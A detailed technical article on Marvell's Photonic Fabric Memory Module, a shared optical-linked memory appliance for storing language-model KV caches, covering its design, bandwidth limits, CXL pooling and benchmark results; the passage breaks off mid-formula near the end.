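# Marvell's Photonic Fabric Memory Module: shared memory for AI servers over optical links

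## What Marvell showed and the memory shortage it addresses

The American chipmaker Marvell is developing the Photonic Fabric Memory Module, a memory device for AI data centers. Servers connect to it over optical fibre instead of the copper wiring that normally connects memory to a processor, so the memory can sit in a separate box some distance away, where several servers can share it. Marvell obtained the technology, which it calls Photonic Fabric, by buying the start-up Celestial AI. The module is meant mainly to store the intermediate results that a large language model keeps while it processes a long conversation or document. In busy services, those results can take up more memory than the servers have.

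Marvell showed the module in October 2026. *32 TB RAM for your GPUs* (Amir, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, relayed claims that the module uses light to link up to 16 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation), gives them 32 TB of memory, and cuts capital spending. It is unclear where Marvell showed it. According to Marvell, a senior director from its Photonic Fabric business was due to speak at an optics summit in Sunnyvale, California, on 20 October, but nothing connects the talk to the showing of the module. Marvell had already promoted the module in August at FMS, a trade show for memory and storage.

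According to Amir's summary, Marvell also wants to stop GPUs acting as "the world's most expensive memory controller". A memory controller is the circuit that fetches and stores data for a processor, and the complaint is that data center operators buy GPUs partly for the memory that comes with them. Celestial AI's co-founder Preet Virk told Chen and Chen in December 2025, in *Why photons beat copper in AI factories*, that customers often buy more AI processors than they need simply to get more fast memory. The trade site Gazettabyte reported Celestial AI's example of a recommendation model that typically occupies 56 GPUs because of its size in memory, not the computing it requires. The spending claim rests on this reasoning, which comes from the seller and leaves out what the appliance itself would cost.

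### One module, sixteen modules and "16 GPUs"

A reader of the headline could easily conclude that one module holds 32 TB and serves 16 GPUs. Neither is right.

According to Marvell, a single module takes up to eight sticks of DDR5, the ordinary memory that servers use, and adds 72 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is much faster than DDR5 but costs more per gigabyte, and it normally sits right beside a processor. The fullest technical account of the design is *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference*, in which Marvell engineers Ding, Nishant and colleagues (2026) put the DDR5 limit at 2 TB per module. That works out at 256 GB per stick. Marvell combines sixteen modules in one box, the memory appliance, which holds up to 32 TB of DDR5 and about 1.1 TB of HBM. Celestial AI used to quote 33 TB for its version, which is roughly the total of the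 two kinds of memory.

The first appliance customers could order will probably be smaller. Penguin Solutions, a server maker that plans to deliver samples in 2027, has designed its box for up to 16 TB of DDR5 and 576 GB of HBM, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell and Penguin Plan Shared-Memory Server Samples for 2027* (2026). At 72 GB of HBM per module, that is eight modules, half the headline size.

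Descriptions of the appliance differ on what connects to its 16 ports. In the Celestial AI design that Gazettabyte described, each port connects to one XPU (the industry's term for any AI processor, whether a GPU or a custom chip), and every XPU can reach the whole memory. In the 2026 paper, each port connects to a host, meaning an entire server, through an optical network card. Ding and colleagues mention that an XPU with its own optical chiplet could still attach directly, but they evaluate the version with the card. The host in their simulations is a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, so 16 hosts would have 128 GPUs.

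This reduces each processor's even share of the 32 TB from 2 TB with 16 XPUs to 250 GB with 128 GPUs. Bandwidth per processor also falls, because the card carries 128 GB/s in each direction for the whole server, which leaves 16 GB/s per GPU if all eight load data at once. Each server's share would be 2 TB, no more than the paper's test servers could already hold in ordinary memory, so a fully subscribed appliance would double each server's memory on average rather than multiply it by sixteen. Any further advantage has to come from sharing, since a busy server can use memory that an idle one leaves free, and data that many servers need can be stored once.

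### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole input, often thousands of tokens in parallel, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can do arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each decode step adds only one token per conversation, but the GPU must still read the model's weights and a stored record of all the earlier tokens from memory, so the limit is usually how fast memory can deliver data.

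The stored record is the KV cache. Each layer of the model has an attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. It turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, converts the resulting scores into weights, and adds up the earlier tokens' values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the server computes them once and stores them to avoid reprocessing the entire text for each new token.

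While the model is writing, the cache has to be in HBM or somewhere nearly as fast. Between turns, a user may take several minutes to reply, and meanwhile the cache occupies expensive memory that another conversation could use. The operator can leave it there, move it to cheaper memory and load it back later, or delete it. If the cache is deleted, the next message triggers a fresh prefill of the whole conversation, and the user waits longer for the first token of the answer. That delay, the time to first token, is the measure Marvell's engineers use most. The advantage of loading a cache grows with the length of the input, because loading time rises in proportion to the number of tokens, while the time for the attention part of a prefill rises with the square of that number.

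A conversation still exists as text after a server drops its cache, so the server can rebuild the cache exactly, but rebuilding takes time and computing power. Andy Mills of Penguin Solutions was therefore speaking loosely when he described the problem, in *Memory bottlenecks in AI* (Anthony, 2026), as making sure a model does not forget what its user said ten minutes ago.

Two features of large AI services make it more valuable to keep caches where several servers can reach them. First, many conversations begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its support assistant, and one cached copy of that text can serve them all. Second, some operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs so that they can size each group for its own work. The cache must then move between the groups before the answer can continue, and Ding and colleagues argue that for long inputs this transfer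 accounts for a growing part of the wait.

### How large the cache gets

For a model with standard attention, the size of the cache follows from a short formula:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and each layer stores its own set. Within a layer, attention runs in several parallel units called heads, and the head dimension is the number of values in each key or value vector. The formula uses the number of KV heads, which in many models is smaller than the number of query heads because several query heads share each KV head.

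Ding and colleagues use the example of Meta's LLaMA 70B, which has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. Each token therefore takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB, and a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs about 3.3 GB. Ordinary conversations can reach this length. In the paper's example of a customer support service, each conversation starts with 2,000 tokens of company policy and passes 10,000 after ten to fifteen exchanges.

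The same formula gives these figures for the three standard LLaMA models in Marvell's tests:

| Model | Layers | Cache per token | Cache for 10,000 tokens | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | 32 | 131 KB | 1.3 GB | 13 GB |
| LLaMA 70B | 80 | 328 KB | 3.3 GB | 33 GB |
| LLaMA 405B | 126 | 516 KB | 5.2 GB | 52 GB |

Ding and colleagues report caches of 12 GB and 48 GB for the smallest and largest of these models at 100,000 tokens, which agrees with the table if they counted in binary gigabytes. The cache grows far more slowly than the model. LLaMA 405B has about fifty times as many parameters as LLaMA 8B but needs only four times the cache.

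These models also need relatively large caches. The cache halves if each number is stored in one byte instead of two. The Chinese lab DeepSeek also compressed the keys and values, and its V3 model needs about 70 KB a token, roughly a fifth of what LLaMA 70B needs. The memory a service needs thus depends on model designers' choices, and a hardware maker's example may not reflect the ones that use the least memory.

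Ding and colleagues calculate that Meta would need 8.9 TB of cache per GPU by assigning 3.3 GB to each of its 3.5 billion daily users and dividing the total among its 1.3 million GPUs. The arithmetic is right, but the result is better read as a ceiling than as a requirement, because it assumes that every daily user has a 10,000-token conversation with a 70B model and that Meta keeps all of those caches at the same time. No operator would do that, since most users will not return to most conversations within the hour.

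Even so, demand is clearly rising. Conversations and documents have become longer, and reasoning models add more tokens by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Dave Lazovsky, who runs Marvell's data center networking business, said at an industry event in 2026 that KV caches had grown about tenfold in nine months, according to 张's Chinese-language report, *AI基础设施撞上“墙”*. Lazovsky has a commercial interest in memory demand, and the figure is hard to check from outside the industry, but it is not disputed that the caches are growing.

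### Where a server can keep it

An AI server can keep a cache in three places, each larger and slower than the one before. The table uses the H200 servers from Marvell's tests as an example. The HBM figures are Nvidia's specifications for the H200, the rest come from Ding and colleagues, and the last column is calculated by division. The bottom row gives design figures for the appliance.

| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read a 3.3 GB cache |
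|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on the GPU | 141 GB per GPU, 1.1 TB per server | 4,800 GB/s per GPU | 0.7 ms |
| Server DDR5 | up to 2 TB per server | about 64 GB/s per GPU | 51 ms |
| SSD | several TB, easily extended | about 4 to 6 GB/s | 0.5 to 0.8 s |
| Memory appliance | 32 TB for up to 16 hosts | 128 GB/s per host | 26 ms |

The 64 GB/s in the DDR5 row is the limit of PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and the rest of the server. The memory itself is faster, but its data has to pass through PCIe to reach the GPU. Data from the appliance does too, so a single H200 could not take in 128 GB/s and would need the same 51 ms to load a 3.3 GB cache as it does from the server's own memory. With all eight GPUs loading at once, Ding and colleagues measured 165 GB/s from server memory, somewhat more than the optical card can carry.

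The tiers fall short in capacity. With LLaMA 405B, an input of 100,000 tokens needs a 52 GB cache. The model's weights fill about 810 GB of the 1.1 TB of HBM, leaving room for six such caches, and two terabytes of DDR5 hold 38 more. This is why Ding and colleagues write that server memory supports only tens of long-context users. Once that memory is full, the server has to evict a cache for each one it adds, and users whose caches were evicted must wait for a full prefill. The appliance's 32 TB would hold about 620 caches. For LLaMA 70B with conversations of 10,000 tokens, server memory holds roughly 600 caches and the appliance would hold roughly 9,800, so the shortage depends heavily on what a service does, and a chatbot that answers brief questions may never run into it.

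SSDs have the capacity, but they are 10 to 15 times slower than the path from server memory to the GPU. Ding and colleagues found that loading a cache from an SSD can take longer than recomputing it. Marvell calls SSDs unsuitable for active inference in its blog post about the technology, but the company's own tests don't support a claim that strong. In its tests with LLaMA 405B, loading the cache from an SSD was always faster than recomputing it.

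From this, the engineers derive a target of tens of terabytes at more than 100 GB/s. The appliance meets it with 32 TB and 128 GB/s, which is unsurprising because its designers set the target. Marvell presents the appliance as a new tier between server memory and storage, but the design aims for about the bandwidth of server memory with a capacity more typical of storage.

### CXL and memory pooling

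Servers would reach the appliance through Compute Express Link (CXL), a standard that lets a processor use memory outside its own board much as it uses the memory on it. CXL runs over the same physical connections as PCIe. A program reads or writes an address, and the hardware moves the data. Over a network, software has to set up each transfer as a message, which according to the paper adds 2 to 50 microseconds, while a CXL access takes well under one. An operator can connect several servers to the same external memory and treat it as a pool. The simplest kind of pool gives each server a private portion and resizes the portions as needs change. A more ambitious kind lets several servers read the same data, so they can all use a single copy of a KV cache.

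Processors keep private copies of data they have recently used, so a server may go on reading an old copy after another server has changed the original, unless software prevents it. Preventing it adds overhead. Downing (2026), in *Shared CXL memory pools come with steep software tax*, reported a University of Texas at Arlington test in which four servers shared one pool, and the overhead was high enough to cast doubt on larger groups. Optical links alone do not solve this problem.

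They could improve the wiring. Today's CXL pools use copper cables and electrical switches. Ding and colleagues write that copper reaches only a few metres without extra power-hungry chips, that each switch on the path adds 70 to 500 nanoseconds, and that a 32 TB pool would need an impractical number of switches. Marvell's own products cast doubt on the last point. Futurum's *Marvell Scales AI Memory to 48TB Behind a Single CXL Switch* reports that the company announced an electrical CXL switch the same summer that connects 16 or 32 hosts to as much as 48 TB. In mid-October Marvell also cited the growth of KV caches as a reason to buy its CXL expanders, which add memory to servers without any optics. Since a large shared pool does not require optical links, the case for the optical version has to rest on distance and delay. Both depend on how Marvell connects the sixteen modules to the sixteen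 ports.

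## How the module and the appliance work

Sixteen modules connect to the appliance's sixteen ports through plain glass fibre. They need no switch box in between because each module's chip contains a small switch, next to its memory controllers and optical links. The paper by Ding and colleagues describes the design in detail, as does an earlier paper by Ding and Diep (2025), which presented Celestial AI's original version. Most of the figures in both papers are design specifications, and the engineers had not yet tested a complete appliance when the later paper appeared.

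### Inside a module

A module is a single package containing several chips. Its base is a photonic interposer, a piece of silicon with tiny channels called waveguides that carry light across it. The base supports the main electronic chip and two 36 GB stacks of HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia uses in the H200. The electronic chip controls eight DDR5 channels that lead out of the package, one for each memory stick.

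Chips usually exchange data through circuits along their edges, a space engineers call the beachfront. This space is scarce because HBM has to connect there too. In *Celestial AI Photonic Fabric Module*, Celestial AI's chief technology officer, Winterbottom (2025), showed a chip with its optical circuits in the middle instead, directly above the interposer. The hardware site ServeTheHome noted in its coverage of the talk that this leaves the rest of the chip for electrical connections such as HBM. In Winterbottom's drawing, DDR5 controllers line two sides of the chip and HBM controllers occupy a third.

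The HBM normally serves as a cache for the DDR5. When a server reads data, the module returns it from HBM if it has a copy there and otherwise fetches it from DDR5. The cache is write-through, meaning that writes go to both memories. The DDR5 therefore always holds the latest version, and the module can overwrite anything in the HBM without saving it first. An operator can also add the HBM to the shared pool as extra capacity.

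In the version that Ding and colleagues emulated, each location in the DDR5 can be copied to only one place in the HBM. The DDR5 holds 2 TB and the HBM holds 72 GB, so about 28 locations share each place. Lookups are simple because the chip only has to check one place. But if servers keep using two pieces of data that share a place, each will keep replacing the other.

The module can match the bandwidth and latency of HBM3E only for data that is in its HBM, which can hold 3.5% as much as its DDR5. The description in *Photonic Fabric*, a Celestial AI conference talk (Mahatme, 2025), of "Bandwidth & Latency of HBM3E with Capacity & Cost of DDR5" can therefore be true only of that data. The appliance is mainly meant to keep conversations while their users are away. If a user returns after several minutes, newer data may well have replaced their conversation's cache in the HBM, and the module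 will then have to read the cache from DDR5.

### Putting data on a beam of light

The module gets its light from a separate laser unit, which sends a steady beam through a fibre. A grating coupler, a patch of fine ridges on the interposer, steers the light into a waveguide. A modulator then encodes data onto the beam.

Marvell uses electro-absorption modulators, which are strips of germanium-silicon less than a tenth of a millimetre long. Each strip lets most of the light through until the chip applies a voltage, which makes the material absorb more light and dims the beam. A receiver can read bright as one and dim as zero, and the chip can switch between them 56 billion times a second. At the other end of the fibre, a photodiode converts the changing brightness back into an electric current, which an amplifier strengthens so that the receiving chip can recover the bits.

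The circuit that drives each modulator sits directly above it. According to Gazettabyte, this short connection keeps the signal clean enough for the receiver to work without a digital signal processor. Many optical links need one to repair distorted signals, but it adds delay and increases power use.

There were two obvious alternatives. A micro-ring modulator is a tiny loop of waveguide beside the main one. Light enters the loop only if its wavelength fits a whole number of times around it, so a voltage that changes the fit slightly can block the beam or let it pass. Heat changes the fit as well. A Mach-Zehnder modulator splits the beam into two arms, delays the light in one of them and recombines the two so that they either reinforce or cancel each other. It tolerates heat, but it needs a long device to produce enough delay. Winterbottom compared the three types as follows:

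| | Electro-absorption | Micro-ring | Mach-Zehnder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | about 50 µm | under 50 µm | 1,000 to 1,200 µm |
| Temperature change it tolerates | over 50 °C | under 1 °C | over 50 °C |
| Power | low | low | high |
| Range of usable wavelengths | 30 nm | under 1 nm | broad |

The modulators must be small because a module needs many of them under one chip, and a Mach-Zehnder device is more than twenty times as long as the other types. They must also tolerate temperature changes because they sit directly beneath working electronics, which heat up and cool down with the load. Celestial AI claims that its modulators cope with swings of more than 85 °C and changes as fast as 200 °C per second, according to the trade site Converge Digest. The wider range depends on applying a steady bias voltage, according to Winterbottom's slides.

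The comparison comes from a seller and is somewhat unfair to micro-rings. Manufacturers can keep a ring at the right wavelength by tuning it continuously. Ding and colleagues object that tuning uses power, although Winterbottom's own table rates rings as low-power devices. Winterbottom also called electro-absorption the only solution for linking AI processors at close range, but Lazovsky, then Celestial AI's chief executive, said in Gazettabyte's *The computing problem of our time* that many companies use rings when they package optics with a chip. The heat argument is probably strongest for optics inside the package of a GPU that draws many hundreds of watts, and weaker for a memory module.

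The optical link has more physical evidence behind it than any other part of the design. For the module's photonics, Ding and colleagues cite a paper on a 56 Gbps optical transceiver by Balamurugan and colleagues (2026), who stacked a photonic chip containing electro-absorption modulators with an electronic chip. Winterbottom reported that test chips used 2.4 picojoules per bit for the electronics and 0.7 for the laser. At the module's full optical bandwidth of 7.2 Tbps, the optical links would use about 22 watts per module, or about 360 watts for sixteen modules, not counting power for the memory.

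### One read from request to reply

Suppose that a program on a server reads a value from the appliance. The read goes through these steps:

1. The server's processor finds no copy of the value in its own caches. The address belongs to the range assigned to the appliance, so the processor sends a read request for 64 bytes through its CXL port.
2. The optical network card unpacks the CXL request and puts its contents into a Photonic Fabric packet. The address determines which of the sixteen modules holds the data, and the card sends the packet along the link to that module.
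3. The light travels through the fibre to a port on the front of the appliance and through the fibre shuffle behind it. Nothing on this stretch reads the packet or uses power.
4. The module converts the light back into an electrical signal and checks it for errors. It then looks for the data in HBM and, if there is no copy there, fetches it from DDR5.
5. The reply returns over the same optical link. The card repackages it as a CXL response, and the processor receives its 64 bytes.

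The link corrects small transmission errors using extra bits sent with each packet, and resends packets it can't repair. Packets are short and fixed in size, which Gazettabyte says keeps the delay low and makes this kind of error correction efficient.

A GPU loads a KV cache in much the same way, but with far more reads, about 51 million for the 3.3 GB cache of a 10,000-token conversation with LLaMA 70B. The GPU's copy hardware keeps many reads in progress at once, so the delay of a single read has little effect on the total loading time. The data has to pass through the server, from the network card to the processor and then over PCIe to the GPU.

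Marvell gave a limit of 30 metres for the distance to the appliance in its blog post, but 50 metres in its August press release. Ding and colleagues put the reach at more than 100 metres. They stress that the power an optical link uses does not depend on its length. The delay increases with length, because light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of fibre. At 30 metres, the fibre adds about 300 nanoseconds to each round trip, roughly as long as a whole read took in Ding and colleagues' emulation of the chips. At 100 metres, it would add about a microsecond.

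### 256 fixed paths and the "115 Tbps switch"

Behind the front panel, the connection from each port fans out into sixteen optical paths, one to each module. The sixteen ports have 256 paths in total, giving every server its own route to every module. The fibre shuffle is the arrangement of glass that makes these connections. It has no moving parts or electronics, and nobody can reconfigure it while the appliance is running. Ding and colleagues point out that Nvidia also uses a fibre shuffle, inside its SN6800 network switch, to connect several switching chips.

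Mahatme's slides show an electronic switch inside each module's chip, with sixteen ports of 448 Gbps. That gives about 7.2 Tbps per module and 115 Tbps for all sixteen modules. These switches sit at the ends of the fibres, and the fibre shuffle between them does no switching. This explains the seemingly conflicting descriptions in the two design papers. Ding and Diep credited the appliance with 115 Tbps of "all-to-all digital switching", which is the combined capacity of the modules' switches, while Ding and colleagues call the later design switch-free.

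The design removes the separate switch that sits between servers and memory in a large electrical CXL pool. Electronics in the network card still direct each request to one of sixteen outgoing links, and electronics in the module direct it to the right memory channel. A request never waits in another device between the card and the module while traffic from other servers goes through.

In Celestial AI's 2025 design, the appliance's switches were also meant to carry traffic between XPUs, not just to memory. GPUs that work on one model regularly have to add up partial results and share the total. Ding and Diep proposed that each XPU could write its part into the shared memory, where all the others could read it, instead of passing the parts around in several synchronized steps. The version with network cards serves only as memory, so its 115 Tbps is a poor guide to the bandwidth a customer's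 servers would get.

Because the paths are fixed, traffic on one path can't use another's spare capacity. A server that needs data from only one module gets a sixteenth of its port's bandwidth while the other fifteen paths sit idle, whereas a conventional switch could give that module the whole port. The number of paths also grows quickly with the size of the appliance. One with 32 ports and 32 modules would need 1,024 paths, and every module's chip would need twice as many ports. Ding and Diep suggested connecting several appliances in tiers to reach 128 or 256 XPUs, but some traffic would then presumably pass through additional chips, which would bring back part of the delay that the shuffle avoids.

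Servers can still slow each other down even though the fibres keep their traffic apart, because sixteen servers that read from the same module compete for its memory. Ding and colleagues, however, write that each host keeps its full 128 GB/s regardless of what the others do. The design reduces the risk of slowdowns by interleaving, or spreading each large transfer across all sixteen modules. Most requests then arrive evenly, and a popular piece of data is less likely to overload one module.

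### How much data gets through

The appliance's 32 TB of DDR5 takes up 128 sticks. Gazettabyte described Celestial AI's version as two rack units high, about 9 centimetres. An ordinary two-processor server of that height holds perhaps 24 or 32 sticks. Penguin's smaller appliance would need 64 sticks, half as many as the larger one. ServerNews' *«Фотонная» память для ИИ* (2026) lists the smaller appliance's total bandwidth as 57.6 Tbps, eight times 7.2 Tbps.

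Gazettabyte reported the module's 7.2 Tbps bandwidth as the rate in each direction, while Ding and colleagues call it bidirectional. Their emulation results suggest that it is the sum of both directions. In that case, each of the module's sixteen ports carries 224 Gbps, or 28 GB/s, each way. Ding and colleagues measured 25.6 GB/s of useful data per port, which leaves a plausible 9% for error correction and other overhead. If the 7.2 Tbps applied to each direction, the measured rate would be less than half of each port's capacity, even though they describe the ports as fully used.

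One server can therefore read 25.6 GB/s from one module and, through a single port, about 410 GB/s from all sixteen. But the optical network card connects to the server through a PCIe 6 slot, which carries only 128 GB/s each way. Five modules are enough to fill the slot, and more than two thirds of the port's capacity goes unused. Mahatme's slides give 2 Tbps for the card, which is the same limit counted in both directions.

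| Connection | Bandwidth in one direction |
|---|---|
| One port to one module | 25.6 GB/s |
| One port to all sixteen modules | about 410 GB/s |
| One server through its network card | 128 GB/s |
| Each of eight GPUs sharing that card | 16 GB/s |
| An H100 GPU to its own HBM | 3,350 GB/s |

An H100 thus reads its own memory about 200 times as fast as it could read the appliance while seven other GPUs are using the same card. This rules out decoding straight from the appliance, because each new token requires reading the whole KV cache. If eight GPUs each read a different 3.3 GB cache from the appliance, each read would take a fifth of a second, limiting each conversation to at most five tokens a second. Reading a cache of that size from an H100's own HBM takes about a millisecond. The server therefore has to copy a cache into HBM before it continues a conversation. The appliance can shorten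 the wait for the first token, but it doesn't speed up later tokens unless its extra memory lets an operator organize the work differently.

The 128 GB/s also requires a server with PCIe 6. Mahatme's slides list the card as compatible with CXL 2.0, which runs over PCIe 5 at half the speed. A PCIe 5 server would get about 64 GB/s from the appliance, or 8 GB/s for each of eight GPUs. Ding and colleagues' simulation gives an H200 server the full 128 GB/s, although they report that the H200 machines they rented for their measurements had PCIe 5 connections.

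The network card also makes the HBM in the modules less important. If all sixteen servers load data at full speed and interleaving spreads it evenly, each module has to supply 128 GB/s. Eight channels of DDR5-4800, a common and fairly slow grade, can deliver about 307 GB/s at best, so DDR5 alone should be enough for most large transfers. HBM would still help with small, scattered reads, which are inefficient on DDR5, and when many servers read the same data. It would matter most with directly connected XPUs, because sixteen of them could draw 410 GB/s from every module. A customer who buys the version with network cards pays for more than a terabyte of costly HBM that the cards can't fully use.

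### Network card or optical chiplet

The card's main advantage is that it fits into a standard slot. The server's maker doesn't have to change the GPUs, and the processor treats the appliance as CXL memory, which Linux already supports. The card is therefore the quickest way to bring the appliance into a data center if the servers have suitable CXL ports.

The optical chiplet is a small chip in the same package as the XPU. Virk said in *Photonic Fabric based Scale-Up Network for Chip-to-Chip & Chip-to-Memory Connectivity* (2024) that the chiplet takes up less of the XPU's edge than one stack of HBM and connects through standard chip-to-chip interfaces. The first generation carries 14.4 Tbps. Since the data no longer passes through a PCIe slot or the server's processor, an XPU could use its port's full 410 GB/s, about 25 times what each GPU gets when eight share a card.

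An XPU has to be designed around the chiplet, so an operator can't add one to an H100 that is already in a server. The XPU's designer may also have to give up a stack of HBM, because Ding and Diep proposed putting the chiplet in its place. The H100's five stacks together hold 80 GB and deliver 3,350 GB/s, so each contributes 16 GB and 670 GB/s. Replacing one with a 410 GB/s connection to the appliance would add terabytes of capacity but reduce the GPU's total memory bandwidth by about 8%.

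Ding and Diep wrote that bandwidth would rise along with capacity. That could be true if each XPU used two ports, which would total about 820 GB/s, and a 14.4 Tbps chiplet looks capable of filling both. But one appliance would then serve eight XPUs instead of sixteen. Their description of 32 TB "at full HBM3E bandwidth" is misleading on these figures. The HBM inside the appliance may run at full speed, but one port can deliver only about an eighth of the bandwidth an H100 gets from its own HBM.

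Marvell still presents the chiplet as a central part of the technology. Its product page, *Photonic Fabric Technology*, describes chiplets inside XPUs that extend the fast network between processors from one rack to several. Gazettabyte reported in 2025 that Celestial AI intended the card for servers that need a large memory for work other than AI. A year later, Marvell's engineers evaluated the card version for language models. The change makes sense for a company that wants to sell appliances before anyone has redesigned a GPU, but it means that the bandwidth in Celestial AI's original pitch doesn't apply to the system that Ding and colleagues tested.

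### How several servers use the same memory

When a server starts, its firmware detects the appliance as a CXL memory device, reads its capacity and assigns it a range of addresses. Ding and colleagues keep the appliance separate from the server's general memory, as a device that a program has to open explicitly, so that the software running the language model decides what to store there. Linux could instead add the range to general memory, but it might then put any data there.

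That software maps the appliance into its own address space so it can read and write the pool like ordinary memory. It also registers the pool with CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. Registration stops the operating system from moving the memory and lets the GPUs copy data to and from it directly. The GPUs transfer the KV caches themselves, while the server's processor handles only the small shared records, such as the index of where each cache block is stored.

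Each server may map the pool at a different starting address. If one server stored an ordinary memory address in the index, another might use it and access the wrong location. The shared records therefore give every location as a distance from the start of the pool, which is the same for all servers.

The harder problem is making sure that a server never reads data that another has only half written, or an old copy in its own processor's cache. Ding and colleagues solve it with a method they call a rendezvous. In a service that runs prefill and decode on separate servers, the prefill server's GPU writes the KV cache to the appliance. The prefill server waits for the GPU to report that the transfer is complete, then posts a signal at an agreed place in the shared memory. The decode server must see that signal before it reads the cache. One signal can cover a large amount of data, so the servers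 don't need to flush their processor caches after every small change to the shared records.

The method suits KV caches because a server writes each block once and then only reads it. It would work less well for data that several servers keep changing, such as the shared index, where every server has to add and remove entries. Winterbottom and Mahatme both listed hardware semaphores among the module's features. These are built-in locks that can let one server at a time change a shared record. Ding and colleagues don't discuss these locks or explain how a server would know when it can safely delete a block that another server might still be reading.

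Nobody has published a test of the rendezvous method on this system. The emulated hardware had one network card and one module, and the simulation covered a single server. Ding and colleagues leave experiments with several servers for later work. Researchers in Texas found heavy software overhead when four servers shared a CXL pool. The same problem could occur here, although synchronizing once per transfer should add less overhead than synchronizing at every write.

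A customer would also need software to connect the appliance to the programs that run language models. Ding and colleagues plan to support three of them through their existing plug-in interfaces, without changing the programs themselves:

- vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, would get a connector that copies KV caches between the GPUs and the appliance and looks up blocks in the shared index.
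- SGLang, a similar program, already has a system for moving caches between kinds of memory. The appliance would become another level in it, between the GPU's HBM and the server's own DDR5.
- Dynamo, Nvidia's software for coordinating many servers, would get a plug-in for its data-transfer library. Other programs that use this library could then reach the appliance too.

The paper describes the connectors as future work, although Marvell advertises compatibility with existing AI software. The interfaces they would use do exist, and the programs' makers wouldn't have to rewrite anything. The plan for SGLang also differs from Marvell's usual description of the appliance as a level below server memory. A server can read its own DDR5 at least as fast as it can read the appliance, so an operator would normally want to fill the DDR5 first, except when storing caches that other servers are likely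 to need.

### If a module or the appliance fails

When servers share memory, a failure in it can affect all of them. The two design papers and Marvell's public descriptions of the product don't explain what would happen to the other servers if a module or the whole appliance stopped working. Mahatme's slides mention software for reliability and for predicting faults, but give no details.

Interleaving makes a module failure more serious. The appliance spreads each large transfer over all sixteen modules, so losing one would leave gaps in nearly every KV cache, including those of servers otherwise unaffected by the fault. Unless the appliance stores spare copies or can rebuild the missing data, one failed module could make most of the pool useless. Spare copies would take up some of the 32 TB, and no published capacity figure allows for them.

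The servers could recompute the lost caches, but up to sixteen of them would have to do so at about the same time, and users would notice the delay. An operator would need to have enough spare computing power for the extra work or accept slower service until the caches were rebuilt.

A server can also crash if a read it makes from CXL memory never gets a response, because processors are designed on the assumption that memory will respond. The CXL standard includes optional ways to contain such errors, but Ding and colleagues don't say whether the network card or the appliance uses them. If a server crashed before posting its rendezvous signal, the others would never use the unfinished cache. If it crashed while changing the shared index, it could leave behind a damaged record or a lock that is never released, and the remaining servers would need a way to repair the index before they could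 rely on the pool again.

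## Measurements on existing GPUs: reloading the KV cache instead of recomputing it

The appliance makes sense only if a server can load a stored KV cache much faster than it can recompute it. Ding and colleagues tested this on GPUs that data centers already use, with the caches in ordinary server memory or on SSDs. They used no Photonic Fabric hardware, so their results show the benefit of a large, fast cache store regardless of the hardware it is built from. They also describe an ideal case in which the whole cache for every request is already stored.

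### The repeated-request benchmark

The engineers ran the models with vLLM and added LMCache, an open-source program that copies KV caches out of the GPU and brings them back when a matching request arrives. Each test had three phases:

1. The engineers submitted a batch of 1 to 32 prompts, each between 1,000 and 4 million tokens long. The model ran a full prefill and produced the KV cache.
2. LMCache moved the cache to server memory or to an SSD.
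3. The engineers submitted the same prompts again and measured how long the server took to load the cache. For comparison, they also timed a full recomputation with no stored cache.

The speedup is the recomputation time divided by the loading time, so a figure below 1 means loading was slower. The A100, Nvidia's 2020 data center GPU, was in a local server with a 32 GB/s PCIe link. The newer H100s and H200s were in rented cloud machines with 64 GB/s links. Larger models ran on several GPUs using tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across the GPUs.

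| Model | GPUs | Longest prompt | Speedup from server memory | Speedup from SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | 1 A100 | 100,000 | 3.3 to 27.5 | 0.53 to 1.72 |
| LLaMA 8B | 1 H100 | 100,000 | 1.9 to 11.8 | not tested |
| LLaMA 8B | 1 H200 | 100,000 | 1.5 to 17.2 | 0.38 to 1.27 |
| LLaMA 70B | 2 H200s | 100,000 | 2.7 to 51.4 | not tested |
| LLaMA 405B | 8 H200s | 100,000 | 2.7 to 100 | 2.1 to 9.7 |
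| LLaMA Maverick | 8 H200s | 1 million | 2.7 to 23.1 | not tested |
| LLaMA Scout | 8 H200s | 4 million | 2.6 to 54.6 | not tested |

In every configuration, loading the KV cache from server memory was faster than recomputing it. The speedup rose with prompt length and batch size, so the highest figures presumably come from the longest prompts in large batches, and a short prompt sent alone gained far less.

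The old A100 gained more from stored caches than the H200 did. An H200 does arithmetic about three times as fast, but its PCIe link is only twice as fast, so recomputing takes less time relative to loading than it does on the A100. If GPUs keep improving faster than their links, the advantage of loading will shrink. The H100 did worse than the H200 even though Nvidia rates the two equally for arithmetic and PCIe bandwidth. Differences between the rented machines may therefore have affected the results too.

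SSDs were of little use for the 8B model, because a GPU recomputes a small model's cache so quickly that loading it from an SSD saves little or no time. On the A100, SSDs helped only with prompts longer than 50,000 tokens. The paper's text attributes the lowest figure, 0.38, to the A100, but its results table lists it under the H200.

With LLaMA 405B, the best speedup was 9.7 times from SSD and 100 times from memory. This suggests that the SSD storage delivered about 16 GB/s, several times what a single drive usually provides. Servers with several fast drives can narrow the gap further. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of the team's own storage software, server memory was only about 2.5 times as fast to read as the local SSDs. The 10- to 15-fold gap that Marvell's engineers use to argue for a new tier is therefore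 not inherent to SSD storage.

### Why large models and long prompts gain most

Ding and colleagues approximate the two times for models without experts as follows:

recompute time = b × (2sP + 2s²HDL) / R

load time = K + b × s × α

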